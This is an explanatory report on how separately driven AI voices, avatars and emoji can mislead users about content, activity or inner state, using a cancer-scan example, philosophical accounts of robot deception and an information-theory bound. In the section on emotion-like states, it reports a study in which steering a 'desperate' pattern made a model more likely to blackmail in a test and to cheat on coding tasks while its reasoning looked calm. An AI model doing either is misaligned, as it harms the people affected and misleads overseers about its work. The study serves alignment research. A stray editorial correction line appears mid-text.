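# Honesty of AI voices, avatars and emoji that are driven separately from the language model

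## How an AI system gets a voice, a face or emoji

Many AI products now talk, and some have a face. Their words usually come from a language model, a program that generates text. The voice, facial movements and emoji reactions often come from other programs, which may have no access to what produced the words. Users perceive all of this as one speaker, and people are used to judging a speaker's confidence, attention and feelings from tone. The voice, face or emoji can therefore mislead users even when everything the product says is true.

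More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Faces are newer than voices. Google launched a video persona for business customers' support agents in September 2026, and Meta began adding animated avatars to its Muse assistant that November, as announced in *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026).

In this report, the display is everything the user perceives besides the words, including tone of voice, face, gesture, listening sounds and emoji. A display component is any part of a system that produces a display. In linguistics, prosody is the pitch, pace, loudness, pauses and voice quality of speech.

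### Text has no tone of voice

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token can correspond to a word, part of a word, a single character or a byte. For Anthropic's model, Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters. In its basic training, the model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, and it produces a reply in the same way, one token at a time.

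Suppose a system for reporting medical results produces this sentence: "The scan shows no clear sign of cancer, but the image is poor and should be repeated." The tokens determine the words and their order, but not how high the voice is, where it slows down, or whether the second half gets the same weight as the first. A doctor could read the sentence gravely, flatly or with a smile, and the transcript would be the same each time.

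A given text has many plausible spoken versions, which speech engineers call the one-to-many problem (*Causal Prosody Mediation for Text-to-Speech*, 2026). The system that turns text into sound has to supply the details that the text leaves out. FastSpeech2, the speech model that paper builds on, has separate predictors for the duration, pitch and energy of the sounds. Exclamation marks, italics and emoji can substitute for tone in writing, but they only narrow the range of possible readings.

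Some of what goes missing is part of what the sentence means. The scan sentence sounds like an all-clear if the stress falls on "no", but if it falls on "clear", the listener may well suspect that there was an unclear sign. In a plainer example from *Knowing What to Stress* (Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues, 2026), "The manager booked the flight" corrects a mistake about who did the booking if the stress falls on "manager", and about what was booked if it falls on "flight".

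One benchmark tested whether speech synthesizers can work out the right stress from context. It has 113 sentences, each paired with two contexts that call for stress on different words. To pass a pair, a system had to stress the right word and leave the rival word unstressed in both recordings. When given the context but not told which word to stress, no synthesizer passed more than 3.5% of the pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5, which only had to name the word in writing, got 76.1% of them right. Even when the researchers marked the word explicitly, the best synthesizer passed only 11.5%.

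The true gap is probably smaller than those figures. An automatic detector labeled which words sounded stressed, and its agreement with human listeners was modest, as was the listeners' agreement with one another. A pass also required four correct detections at once. A more reliable result is that supplying the context made no clear difference to any synthesizer tested.

(Correction to the sentence above, which slipped into the first person: it should read only "The sturdier result is that supplying the context made no clear difference to any synthesizer tested.")

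### The parts that add a display

The oldest of these parts is the speech synthesizer, or text-to-speech (TTS) model, which turns written text into audio. Some newer products instead use a voice model, which takes in the user's speech and responds in speech. A third party can set how a voice model speaks. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes how developers can control tone, pace and style through the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer writes for a model. A clinic's developer could ask for a warm, upbeat manner months before a patient's scan.

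A face animator then generates facial movements from the voice. The one in NVIDIA's *Audio2Face-3D NIM Documentation* converts audio into blendshapes, which are numerical settings for parts of a face such as the jaw or the brows. It can detect an emotional tone in the audio, or a developer can specify the emotion directly. In the first case, according to NVIDIA's *audio2face-3d* model page, a built-in emotion recognizer labels the speech and its predictions drive the avatar's expression. If a synthesizer reads the scan sentence brightly, the avatar will probably look cheerful too. The voice and the face will then seem to the patient to confirm each other, even though the expression is based on the voice.

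Google's product generates video instead. *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more human* (McNeal, 2026) describes a persona that combines real-time video generation with speech models and adapts its lip movements and expressions across 97 languages.

A language model can write emoji as part of its text, since tokens can encode any character. A separate reaction layer can also respond to the conversation by attaching an emoji to a message or animating a character beside it. Mico, an animated character for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, is an example of the second approach. Microsoft promoted it as a presence that "listens, reacts, and even changes colors". In August 2026 the company began removing Mico from Copilot's voice conversations, though the character continues as a tutor, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*.

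### Three generations of voice system

OpenAI divides the history of its own voice products into three generations, and the division serves well for the field.

The first is the cascaded system, in which one model transcribes the user's speech, a second writes the reply and a third reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. Engineers can improve each model separately, but only text passes between them, so the user's emotion, prosody and speaking rate cannot influence the language model, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out. If a patient sounds frightened, the language model receives only the patient's words. The speech synthesizer likewise receives only the text of the reply, unless someone has added an instruction about how to read it.

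The second generation replaced the chain with a single speech-to-speech model. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode took in audio and produced audio, which preserved details that transcription loses and shortened the delay. It still worked in turns, so a small program called a turn detector had to guess when the user had finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that guessing too soon cuts the user off and guessing too late makes the reply sluggish. Because one model produces both the words and the tone, the tone can't get lost in a handover, though it may still not fit.

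GPT‑Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, belongs to the third generation. Its voice model listens and speaks at the same time. Many times a second, it speaks, keeps listening, pauses, interrupts or calls a tool. For search or harder reasoning, it passes the task to a backend model, which was GPT‑5.5 at launch and can now be GPT‑6 Astra or another company's model. Uberti and Malkani call this decoupling "talking" from deeper "thinking". This design restores a division that the second generation had removed, since one model may work out what the scan shows while another determines how the news sounds.

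The third generation also makes more use of backchannels, the brief listening sounds such as "mm-hm" that people make while someone else is speaking. OpenAI says ChatGPT uses them "so you know it's following along". Meta says in its full release, which WebWire carried, that the Muse avatar reacts while the user talks "so you can tell it's following along". Both companies are inviting users to treat these sounds and reactions as evidence of what the system is doing.

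The generations overlap. OpenAI kept its two older voice modes available when it launched GPT‑Live, and some businesses that have since adopted the new model used it to replace cascaded systems.

### The scan result in a bright voice

If the system reads the scan sentence to a patient in a bright, reassuring voice, lingering on "no clear sign of cancer" and hurrying through the rest, she might reasonably conclude that the news is good and the repeat scan is a formality. She might also think that the system is confident in the result, or even pleased for her. The text supports none of this. According to the text, the image was poor, which makes the absence of a clear sign weak evidence, and the scan should be repeated. If she believes the news is good, she may be slower to book the repeat scan.

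*The effect of varied physician affect on recall, anxiety, and perceptions* (Shapiro, Boggs and colleagues, 1992) describes a close human parallel. Forty women at risk for breast cancer watched a videotape of an oncologist presenting mammogram results. The oncologist and the results were the same for everyone, but only some of the women saw a version in which the oncologist looked and sounded worried. Those women judged the situation to be more severe, were more anxious, had faster pulses and remembered less of the information.

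This small study used a simulated consultation with a human doctor whose face and voice changed together on video, so it cannot show what a synthetic voice would do alone. It does suggest that delivery could plausibly change how serious a patient thinks the same result is. Replacing a bright voice with a worried one would be a poor solution, because the loss of recall means the patient might forget the instruction to come back.

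The scan example can go wrong in three ways, which call for different evidence:

- Content mismatch: the display suggests a different mood, seriousness or certainty from the words or from the model's actual confidence, as when the bright voice makes an inconclusive scan sound like an all-clear.
- Activity mismatch: the display suggests that the system is listening, thinking or finished when it is not, as when the voice murmurs "mm-hm" to the patient's question about the repeat scan and no part of the system is processing it.
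- Inner-state mismatch: the display suggests a feeling or attitude that the model does not have, or hides one that it has, as when the voice conveys relief on the patient's behalf and nothing in the model corresponds to relief.

A single reply can have all three problems, and fixing one may leave the others. If a developer makes the voice sober enough to suit the poor image, it no longer gives a false all-clear, but it can still convey concern that the model does not have.

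## Deciding what a display claims and when it is false

We have to decide what a tone of voice claims before we can call it false, because it doesn't assert anything the way a sentence does. The practical way to decide is to ask what an ordinary user would take it to mean in that setting. A patient who hears her scan result in a bright voice takes it as good news, so the claim to check is that the news is good.

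Users will not all interpret a display the same way. *Communicative Robot Signals* (2023), a typology of the signals that robots send to people, notes that implicit signals are often harder to decode than explicit ones, especially for people with different backgrounds and expectations. What a display claims therefore depends partly on how many users interpret it each way. If a third of patients hear an all-clear, the voice misleads that third, even if the others interpret it differently.

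Under the same typology, a signal's honesty depends on the information the robot has, not on the facts, so a robot can make an honest mistake. For example, the language model may have good grounds for thinking the scan is clear, and a confident voice may tell the patient so. If a radiologist later finds a tumor, the report was mistaken but not deceptive.

"The information the robot has" becomes ambiguous when separate components produce the words and the voice. The language model may have processed the poor image and written a cautious sentence, while the synthesizer received only that sentence and an instruction to sound upbeat. If we considered only the synthesizer's information, we could not fault the upbeat voice, or almost any other display that a separate component produces. Because the patient is dealing with one speaker, it is fairer to test whether the display fits the information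 available anywhere in the product.

### What would settle each kind of mismatch

Checking for a content mismatch means comparing the display with both the words and the model's actual confidence. Anyone with the recording and a transcript can make the first comparison. The second is harder. Suppose the model writes "The scan is clear", but gives that answer only twelve times when a developer submits the same image twenty times. A firm voice fits the sentence but still misleads, because the sentence already overstates the model's confidence. The patient can't detect this, since it requires querying the model repeatedly or reading the probabilities it assigns to its answers.

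Activity mismatches are easier to settle because computers can log what they do. Timestamps can show whether audio was reaching a model when the voice murmured "mm-hm", and whether any computation was running while the screen showed a thinking animation. Deciding what the signal claims is harder. "Mm-hm" could mean that sound is arriving, that the system is following, or that it agrees. OpenAI and Meta have both told users that such signals show the assistant is following along, which requires more than receiving audio. A signal that plays at every pause, regardless of what the user said, would not meet that standard.

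Outsiders can test this only indirectly. A user could mention an odd detail just before the "mm-hm" and see whether the reply takes it into account. If it does, the system processed the detail at some point, but perhaps only after the user stopped talking. Someone would still need the logs to find out what was happening at the moment of the "mm-hm".

The records are needed to judge whether a typing animation is false. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) audited six chatbots and criticized most of them for revealing replies phrase by phrase. They argue that the full reply usually exists almost at once, so the gradual typing gives a false impression of deliberation. That would be an activity mismatch. But some products display each token as the model produces it, in which case the gradual text accurately shows the work. The audit describes what users saw in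 ten conversations per chatbot, which one author documented with screenshots and notes, so it can't establish what the servers were doing.

It is hard to say which fact would settle whether there is an inner-state mismatch. A relieved-sounding voice might imply that the system feels relief, and there is no accepted test for that. It might instead imply, more modestly, that something inside the model plays the role relief plays in a person, for instance by making its next suggestions less cautious. Researchers who can inspect the model's internal activity can partly check this. Another question is whether any such state influenced the voice at all. The engineers who built the product can often answer this from its design, even if the question about feeling stays open.

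*Automatic Recognition of Facial Displays of Unfelt Emotions* (Kulkarni, Corneanu and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways people manipulate their facial expressions, and its terms are useful for AI displays too. A simulated expression has no genuine emotion behind it, a masked one replaces the felt emotion with another, and a neutralized one hides an emotion behind a blank face. An AI's relieved voice would be simulated if the model had no corresponding emotional state. If the model had some state resembling alarm, a cheerful voice would mask it and a flat one would neutralize it.

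Earlier research that Kulkarni and colleagues review found that untrained observers do barely better than chance at judging whether another person's display reflects a real emotion. Some psychologists have argued that a hidden feeling shows in brief facial movements or changes in pitch. Even if that is true of people, a listener can't rely on it with a separate voice synthesizer, which has no access to any feeling it could reveal.

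### Philosophical accounts of deceptive machines

Much of the philosophical discussion begins with an example from *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), a paper concerned with privacy in the home, in which a robot turns its eyes from the user while a concealed camera keeps recording. The paper proposed a principle of "honest anthropomorphism", which *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) developed into a taxonomy of the ways human-like cues mislead. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (2022), a study of chatbot statements that only a human could truthfully make, describes dishonest anthropomorphism as machines exploiting instinctive reactions to build false trust or persuade deceptively.

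Such a cue can mislead without suggesting any feeling, because a human-like feature leads people to expect human limits. They expect someone who looks away to stop watching, and someone who says goodbye and hangs up to stop listening. A voice assistant that says goodbye but keeps the microphone open exploits this expectation. People also expect a listener to miss a great deal, as human listeners do. In *Block that metaphor*, the journalist Wendy M. Grossman (2018) points out that designers can enable robots to detect tiny reactions that people can't control and assume will go unnoticed. A chatty voice doesn't indicate that the product may be measuring the tremor in the user's voice.

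Grossman heard a conference discussion of an early draft of Leong and Selinger's paper, where one suggestion was to focus on abuse instead of dishonesty, since existing laws bar unfair practices. Abuse might be the better target for a regulator. But a company checking its own product still has to know whether the display is false, because some false displays do harm without any abuse.

*Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) gives a more exact definition. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and does so to serve an ulterior end of its own or of a third party. Danaher distinguishes three types by what the signal is about. External state deception concerns the outside world, as when a medical robot misleads you about your health to tempt you into unnecessary treatment. Superficial state deception occurs when a robot appears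 to have a capacity or internal state that it lacks. Hidden state deception occurs when it conceals one that it has, as when a robot averts its eyes but can still see you through a camera.

Reading the scan result in a bright voice gives a false impression of the patient's health, so it is external state deception, provided it serves some ulterior end. Activity mismatches can be either of the other two kinds. An "mm-hm" with no processing behind it is superficial state deception, because it suggests a capacity that isn't in use. A goodbye followed by recording is hidden state deception, because it conceals that the system is still listening. The difference matters because Danaher thinks hidden state deception is serious and superficial state deception is usually not deception at all.

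Danaher's reason is a position he calls ethical behaviorism. His partner can't inspect his feelings for her and has to go by what he does. He argues that we should treat robots the same way. If a robot's behavior consistently and completely suggests affection, we are justified in responding as if the affection were real, without checking for anything further inside it. He is answering the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling". Painted eyes wouldn't be enough to show that a robot sees, since a robot that sees should also be able to describe your clothes or follow you around the room with its gaze. A robot that acts affectionate and then works against your interests also fails the test, because its behavior is inconsistent.

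Even this lenient view rules out many mismatches, such as a bright voice reading a guarded sentence or an "mm-hm" followed by a reply that ignores the question. The view is less convincing when the display and the words agree. A good synthesizer may detect that a text is sad and use a sad voice every time. That consistency is evidence of how well the synthesizer interprets text, and it would occur whatever was happening in the language model.

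Danaher argues that facts about biology or brains shouldn't outrank behavior. Knowing which component set the tone is a different sort of evidence because it concerns what caused the behavior. People already use this kind of evidence with each other, as when a warm letter means less once they learn that a secretary wrote it. Danaher makes a similar point with his Cyrano de Bergerac question, which refers to Edmond Rostand's play, where Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him. The question is whose motives a robot's signals really serve. For a voice assistant, they may be the motives of a developer who put "warm and upbeat" in the system prompt.

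Danaher reserves his strongest criticism for hidden state deception by companions. Friends and family owe each other a loyalty that buyers and sellers don't, and a company that markets a robot as a friend invites users to expect that loyalty from it. He calls it betrayal if the robot conceals what it does with the user's confidences. He adds that some professionals, such as lawyers, also owe their clients loyalty. A system that tells patients their scan results seems closer to a lawyer than to a friend, and a professional duty of loyalty would not depend on whether the patient had grown fond of the voice.

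### Levels of human-likeness, and the jelly beans

Instead of asking whether a design deceives, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, ask how much humanity the system claims for itself. They distinguish four levels:

- Level 0: the system claims nothing human, like an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner.
- Level 1: it has some human-like features but openly reminds users that it is a machine.
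- Level 2: it says "I" and appears to have aims of its own, and nothing corrects that impression.
- Level 3: it claims emotions, desires or a lasting self.

They suggest Level 1 as the standard for most applications and would allow Level 3 only in rare emergencies, with the user's prior consent.

One of their examples comes from an earlier experiment in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. In one version, the robot reported the count from "my computer vision system". Babel and colleagues place this near Level 1 because the phrase reminds people they are dealing with a machine. In another version, the robot said it would be happy if the participant used its guess. This version approaches Level 3 and was significantly more persuasive.

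The robot's number could have been equally accurate both times. The appeal to its happiness gave participants no information about the jar, but it still influenced their guesses. If the robot had delivered the computer-vision line in a hopeful, slightly pleading voice, the line would still be rated near Level 1 based on a transcript, although listeners might well hear the emotional appeal. Under the framework, wordless movement counts as a human-like claim when it communicates goals or emotions, so tone should count too, but the framework's worked examples depend almost entirely on wording.

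The proposed remedy is also verbal. A vacuum cleaner that announces "I love to vacuum!" jumps to Level 3, and the proposal is to bring it back to Level 1 with a single statement that it is a robot and can't love things. Such a statement can correct a sentence, but it is less clear that it can cancel an affectionate tone that continues afterward, particularly if the product delivers the correction in that same tone.

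The framework is a preliminary draft. It defines deception as deliberate but also counts unintentional design choices. It states an agnostic position on AI sentience but elsewhere calls artificial selfhood "an explicit lie". Its levels are useful for describing how human a design is made to appear, but they can't show whether any particular claim is false.

### Four objections

A synthetic voice's display of emotion might be a performance rather than a lie, like an actor's pretended grief. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, develops a version of this idea by comparing the illusions that speaking machines create to stage magic. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, accept the comparison for audiences who know something about robots and enjoy working out how the trick is done, but think it fits less well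 for young children or for older people with cognitive limitations.

The comparison with theater also fails when people have to act on what a display conveys. A theater audience knows that the grief belongs to a character, and nobody postpones a hospital appointment because of how an actor delivered a line. Calling the display a performance can justify an accent or a persona, and perhaps general friendliness, but it can't justify false certainty about a test result, because the patient has to act on that result.

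A second objection is that users know they are talking to a machine, but this knowledge protects them less than it seems to. Bhat and Long cite research in which middle school students described ChatGPT as "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. Those words don't prove that the students held a false belief, since people also call chairs supportive. But the objection is irrelevant to claims about content and activity, because machines can be more or less certain and can process speech or fail to. A patient who knows the voice is a machine's still doesn't know whether the machine is certain about this scan or whether it processed her question.

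Often, nobody intended the mismatch. For example, a developer might choose a cheerful voice for a clinic's appointment line, and someone might later connect it to test results. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper hold that deception requires the intentional creation of false beliefs. Sharkey and Sharkey disagree, and focus on the person who is deceived. Their examples include the viceroy butterfly, whose markings resemble those of a species that birds avoid, and the ordinary baby dolls that some care homes give to people with dementia. The manufacturers designed the dolls as toys, but some residents believe theirs is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their beds for it. Sharkey and Sharkey judge whether such a deception is wrong by its likely effects on individuals and society, and they don't think the designer's good intentions excuse it.

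Danaher's definition of deception requires an ulterior end, so it would exclude some of these cases. The disagreement is partly about the word "deception", and a company can fix the clinic's voice without resolving it. The patient who delays her repeat scan is no better off if the cheerful voice was an oversight. Intention matters more for blame, and an oversight becomes a choice if the company keeps the voice after an audit shows that patients take it as an all-clear.

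The hardest objection to dismiss is that even a flat voice may not be neutral. A developer might remove expression because a bright voice can suggest good news and a grave one danger, but a flat reading can still suggest that the result is routine or that the speaker doesn't care. Babel and colleagues make a similar concession at Level 0, where they note that people name robot vacuum cleaners even though these claim nothing human.

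A display therefore can't be required to suggest nothing. But a developer can find out what patients conclude from each available voice and choose the one that produces fewer false beliefs about things that matter. If every voice misleads somebody, explicit wording such as "This scan can't rule out cancer, and you need another one" leaves patients less to infer from the tone.

### Emotion-like states inside the model

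Experiments can partly answer whether a language model has anything like an emotion for a voice to match or conceal. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of its Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each of 171 emotions. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion.

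The patterns also appeared in fitting situations outside the stories. When a user reported taking a painkiller, for example, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker as the stated dose became more dangerous. The researchers then artificially strengthened or weakened patterns to see whether they affected behavior. Strengthening "desperate" made the model more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly. Strengthening "calm" had the opposite effect.

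This intervention is the most informative part of the study because it showed that the patterns changed what the model did, which is why the researchers speak of "functional emotions". If the patterns had only accompanied emotional text, they might have been no more than a record of its topic. In some of the programming tests, the model cheated more while its written reasoning stayed composed, so an emotion-like state can influence a model's decisions without showing in its words.

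The study doesn't show that Claude feels anything, and Anthropic's researchers say so. A model that learned from human writing needs some representation of fear to predict what a frightened person will write next, and it could use that representation without experiencing fear. The patterns also tend to track the emotion relevant to the current passage, which may be a fictional character's, so they are not much like a lasting mood. Danaher would probably give more weight to the model's overall behavior than to its internal activity. Turkle would presumably regard both as simulation. The experiments can't settle this disagreement because Danaher and Turkle differ on what would count as evidence of feeling.

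A voice's tone is evidence of an internal state only if that tone is more likely when the state is present than when it is absent. Given the same text and style instruction, a separate synthesizer will produce the same range of readings whether the language model's pattern for "afraid" was strong or weak when it wrote the words. So a trembling or calm voice adds no evidence about whether the model has a fear-like state. Any trace of the state would have to be in the text already, where a patient could find it just as well by reading the transcript.

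In a single speech-to-speech model, by contrast, the internal activity that shapes the words can also shape the tone. But training may have taught the model to sound warm regardless of its internal state. Researchers would have to measure the state and the voice together to find out whether the voice changes with the state.

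## Tracing the tone of voice when a separate synthesizer reads the text

To find out why a clinic's system read the scan result brightly, a developer can start with the request that reached the speech synthesizer. In a cascaded system, this is a message from one program to another, which the product can log. It contains the text of the reply, the name of a voice, a few settings and perhaps an instruction about style. The synthesizer usually has only this message and its training to work from. If the tone reflects anything about this patient's scan, the cause has to be in the message.

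A useful check is whether each item would have been different if the language model had been less sure of its answer. The wording might have changed, but a style instruction the developer had already written would not have.

| What reaches the synthesizer | Who usually sets it | Could it change with the model's confidence in this reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Words and punctuation | The language model | Yes, if the model hedges when it is unsure |
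| Markup or emotion tags | The language model, the developer or another program | Only if whatever adds them has access to that confidence |
| Style prompt | The developer | Rarely, since most developers write one for all replies |
| Voice, speed and expressiveness settings | The developer or the user | No |
| The user's own speech | The user | Not directly |
| The language model's internal activations | Researchers, mostly in experimental systems | Yes |

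Internal activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. A synthesizer that receives the language model's activations gets information about the model's state from them as well as from the words.

### When the synthesizer gets only words

A speech synthesizer learns from recordings of people talking, paired with transcripts. Given new text, it produces speech that resembles how those people said similar things. The scan sentence gives it mixed cues, because "no clear sign" tends to occur in good news and "cancer" in bad. A tone suited to either would be a reasonable guess about how people say such a sentence, made without judging the scan.

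ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, tells customers that punctuation and capital letters affect pacing, and that its Eleven v4 model picks up emotional cues and shifts of tone from the text without a separate setting. The stress benchmark described earlier is a reason to be cautious about how well synthesizers use context, though stress is only one part of tone.

The tone also depends on the choice of voice and its settings. For the earlier Eleven v3, ElevenLabs' *Prompting Eleven v3 (alpha)* describes a "stability" slider as the most important control. At one end, the speech is more emotional but more prone to errors. At the other, it is consistent but responds less to directions. A developer can therefore use the slider to make every reply sound more emotional, including replies about opening hours.

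Many synthesizers also read the same text differently from one attempt to the next. Runware, which offers ElevenLabs voices through its own service, suggests generating two or three takes of an accented or sung line and keeping the best. A live conversation leaves no time for that, so the patient hears the first take.

A developer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. She might generate twenty takes of the scan sentence with the clinic's usual settings, twenty without the style prompt, and twenty in a different voice. If the brightness disappears without the style prompt, the prompt probably caused it. If the brightness remains after both changes, the synthesizer is probably responding to the words, and she could try putting the repeat scan first in the sentence. A single take of each version would be weak evidence, because any difference might be due to chance.

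### Who writes the tags?

Older synthesizers often accept markup that sets pitch, speed and pauses. Newer ones also accept plain-language directions inside the text. A developer using ElevenLabs can put "worried" in square brackets where the delivery should change, and the synthesizer treats it as a stage direction. ElevenLabs' *How do audio tags work with Eleven v3?* lists tags for emotions such as "curious", deliveries such as "whispers", and reactions such as laughs and sighs. Google Cloud describes similar tags for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, along with style prompts that direct the delivery more generally. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS also takes tags for style, pace and delivery, according to Google DeepMind's *Speech generation*.

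A "worried" tag in the log explains why the voice sounded worried, but the developer still has to find out what added it. If a separate program chose the tag by reading the finished reply, it had only the words to go on, so the tag can't add anything to what the words show about the language model's state. If the developer hard-coded the tag for all test results, it reflects a decision about how the clinic should sound.

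The language model could also write the tone tag itself, which might then convey something the words leave out. But a model can write "worried" simply because worry suits the line, as a novelist would. To tell whether the tags reflect the model's confidence, someone would have to compare them with a separate measure of it, such as how often the model gives the same answer to a repeated question. Many products would also strip the tags before showing the user a transcript, so the developer should keep the version sent to the synthesizer.

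Tags don't always work. Runware explains that a voice's training recordings limit how far a tag can change the voice, so one based on a calm speaker won't shout just because a line is tagged "excited". A log can therefore show that the model tagged a line as hesitant when the patient heard a composed reading, so a developer needs the audio as well as the log.

### Claude's voice mode

Claude's voice mode, which Anthropic launched in 2025, shows how much of this an outsider can trace. In *Using voice mode on Claude Mobile Apps*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a May 2025 notice in which Anthropic said it had added ElevenLabs to provide text to speech in the mobile apps of Claude for Work, its business product. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, captured Anthropic's supplier list on July 21, 2026. The list still included ElevenLabs for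 text to speech, again only for Claude for Work.

Two days later Anthropic upgraded voice mode, which had run only on Haiku, a model chosen for speed. Anthropic's *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026) announced that users could now choose the more capable Opus and Sonnet. According to The Next Web's *Claude’s new voice mode isn’t chasing natural. It’s chasing your to-do list*, Anthropic didn't change the underlying voice technology but promised "more to share later this year".

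As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Use voice mode* help page still described a beta feature with a limited set of preset voices. It didn't name the synthesizer or describe what Claude sends to it. Anthropic almost certainly used an outside synthesizer for business customers in July and probably still did in November. The consumer apps probably work the same way, but the supplier list doesn't confirm that. These records also don't show whether Claude sends any tags along with its words.

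Since the July upgrade, a user can switch from Haiku to Opus in the middle of a conversation, which changes the model but not the voice the user picked. If both models answer a question about a contract with "Yes, that clause is enforceable", and neither adds a tag, the synthesizer receives the same request both times. Opus may have had much better grounds for the answer, but the user can't tell that from the voice.

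Users also control part of the delivery, since the settings include the pace of the voice. Anthropic saves conversations in the chat history as text transcripts, so someone who goes back to work out why an answer sounded so certain will find the words but not the tone.

### Why the tone can't reveal more than the text

Information theory gives this limit an exact form. Let S be the language model state of interest, such as its confidence in its answer. Let T be everything the language model passes to the synthesizer, and let A be the audio. The mutual information between S and A, written I(S;A), measures how much the audio reveals about the state on average. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

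If the state can affect the audio only through the text, then:

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;T)

The proof takes one step. The text and the audio together reveal some total amount about the state, and there are two ways to add it up. One starts with the text and adds whatever the audio contributes beyond it. The other starts with the audio and adds whatever the text contributes:

I(S;T) + I(S;A|T) = I(S;A) + I(S;T|A)

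I(S;A|T) is the information that the audio A adds about the model's state S for someone who already has the text T. It is zero here because the synthesizer processes a given text the same way whatever the model's state was. That leaves I(S;A) = I(S;T) − I(S;T|A). Since I(S;T|A) is never negative, the audio can't reveal more about the state than the text does. This is the data-processing inequality.

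Suppose a model is 95% sure of half the scans it reads and 55% sure of the other half, and is right at those rates. It writes "The scan is clear" every time. Which group a scan belongs to is one bit of information. Because the text is always the same, it carries none of that information, and neither can audio synthesized from it.

The voice might still sound firm for one patient and tentative for the next, but the variation is unrelated to the model's confidence. Whichever tone a patient hears, the reading has a 75% chance of being right, the average of 95% and 55%. If a firm voice convinces her that the chance is 95%, she overestimates it by 20 percentage points on average, and by 40 if her scan is in the doubtful group.

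Now suppose the system adds a tag to each reply, "sure" for the first group and "unsure" for the second. The tag carries the missing bit, so I(S;T) rises from zero to one. Whether any of that information reaches the patient depends on how the synthesizer uses the tag. In the table, we assume that patients can always tell a firm reading from a tentative one.

| What the synthesizer does | I(S;T) | I(S;A) | Chance the answer is right if the voice sounds firm | If it sounds tentative |
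|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives no tag | 0 bits | 0 bits | 75% | 75% |
| Always follows the tag | 1 bit | 1 bit | 95% | 55% |
| Follows the tag 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 91% | 59% |
| Always does the opposite | 1 bit | 1 bit | 55% | 95% |

In the third row, one reading in ten has the wrong tone, which loses almost half of the information. In the last row, the synthesizer always swaps the two tones. It still conveys a full bit, because anyone who knew about the swap could decode the tone perfectly, but a patient who trusted the tone would be badly misled. The inequality therefore limits how much evidence a tone can carry, but a tone that carries a lot of evidence isn't necessarily honest.

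The example is extreme because its text contains no clue to the model's confidence. Real models often hedge when they are unsure. If the model writes "probably clear" for the doubtful scans, and the synthesizer slows down on "probably", the tone will follow the model's confidence fairly well. But the synthesizer gets that information only from the text, so someone reading the transcript would have the same evidence.

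Expressive speech can still help listeners notice what the text contains, though a bad reading can obscure it. The inequality applies to what a perfect listener could extract, and real listeners extract less. An anxious or tired patient, for example, may miss a hedge that she would catch if the voice gave it some emphasis.

When applying the inequality, it is easy to overlook that T should, strictly speaking, include the time at which the text arrives. Claude's voice mode pauses between listening and responding. If a model takes longer over harder questions, a long pause may reveal something that is missing from the transcript. It is a poor clue, because a slow connection also causes silence, and Anthropic warns that using several tools at once can add a short delay. For example, a patient might mistake a pause for doubt when the system is looking up her appointment.

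### When the voice responds to the user's mood

The inequality assumes that the synthesizer shares no other source of information with the language model. Some products don't meet that condition because their synthesizers respond to the user as well as to the text. A well-documented example was the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) from Hume AI, a company that specializes in emotional expression. Hume closed access to EVI on November 13, 2026, following the schedule in its *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*.

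EVI could write its own replies or voice those of another company's model, such as Claude or GPT. Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ* sets out the second arrangement in four steps:

1. EVI transcribed the user's speech and scored the emotions it expressed.
2. It sent the transcript to the outside model, along with the scores in text form.
3. The outside model wrote a reply and sent it back.
4. Hume's speech model voiced the reply, choosing its tone and speed from the text, the earlier turns and the user's own speech.

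In Hume AI's account of its work with Claude, EVI reads the outside model's replies "as an actor would read lines". An actor decides how to say a line based on the script and what the other actors are doing. EVI similarly sets the tone of the replies it reads, so that tone isn't evidence of the outside model's confidence in them.

Hume designed the voice to respond to frustration with an apologetic tone and to sadness with a sympathetic one. If a frightened patient asked such a system about her scan, the outside model might write a suitably cautious sentence about the poor-quality image. The voice could read that sentence in a soothing tone because she sounded frightened. She might take the tone as reassurance about the scan when it was a response to her fear. A calmer patient with the same result might hear a more neutral voice and worry more.

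EVI 3 made the tone even harder to trace. Hume AI's *Announcing EVI 3 API* explains that, to avoid a delay, Hume's own model spoke the opening of each reply and the outside model took over as soon as it could. So the first words a patient heard, and the mood they set, could come from a model that had not worked out the answer. The later EVI 4-mini didn't offer these quick openings and always needed an outside model, so a developer tracing a reply had to know which version produced it.

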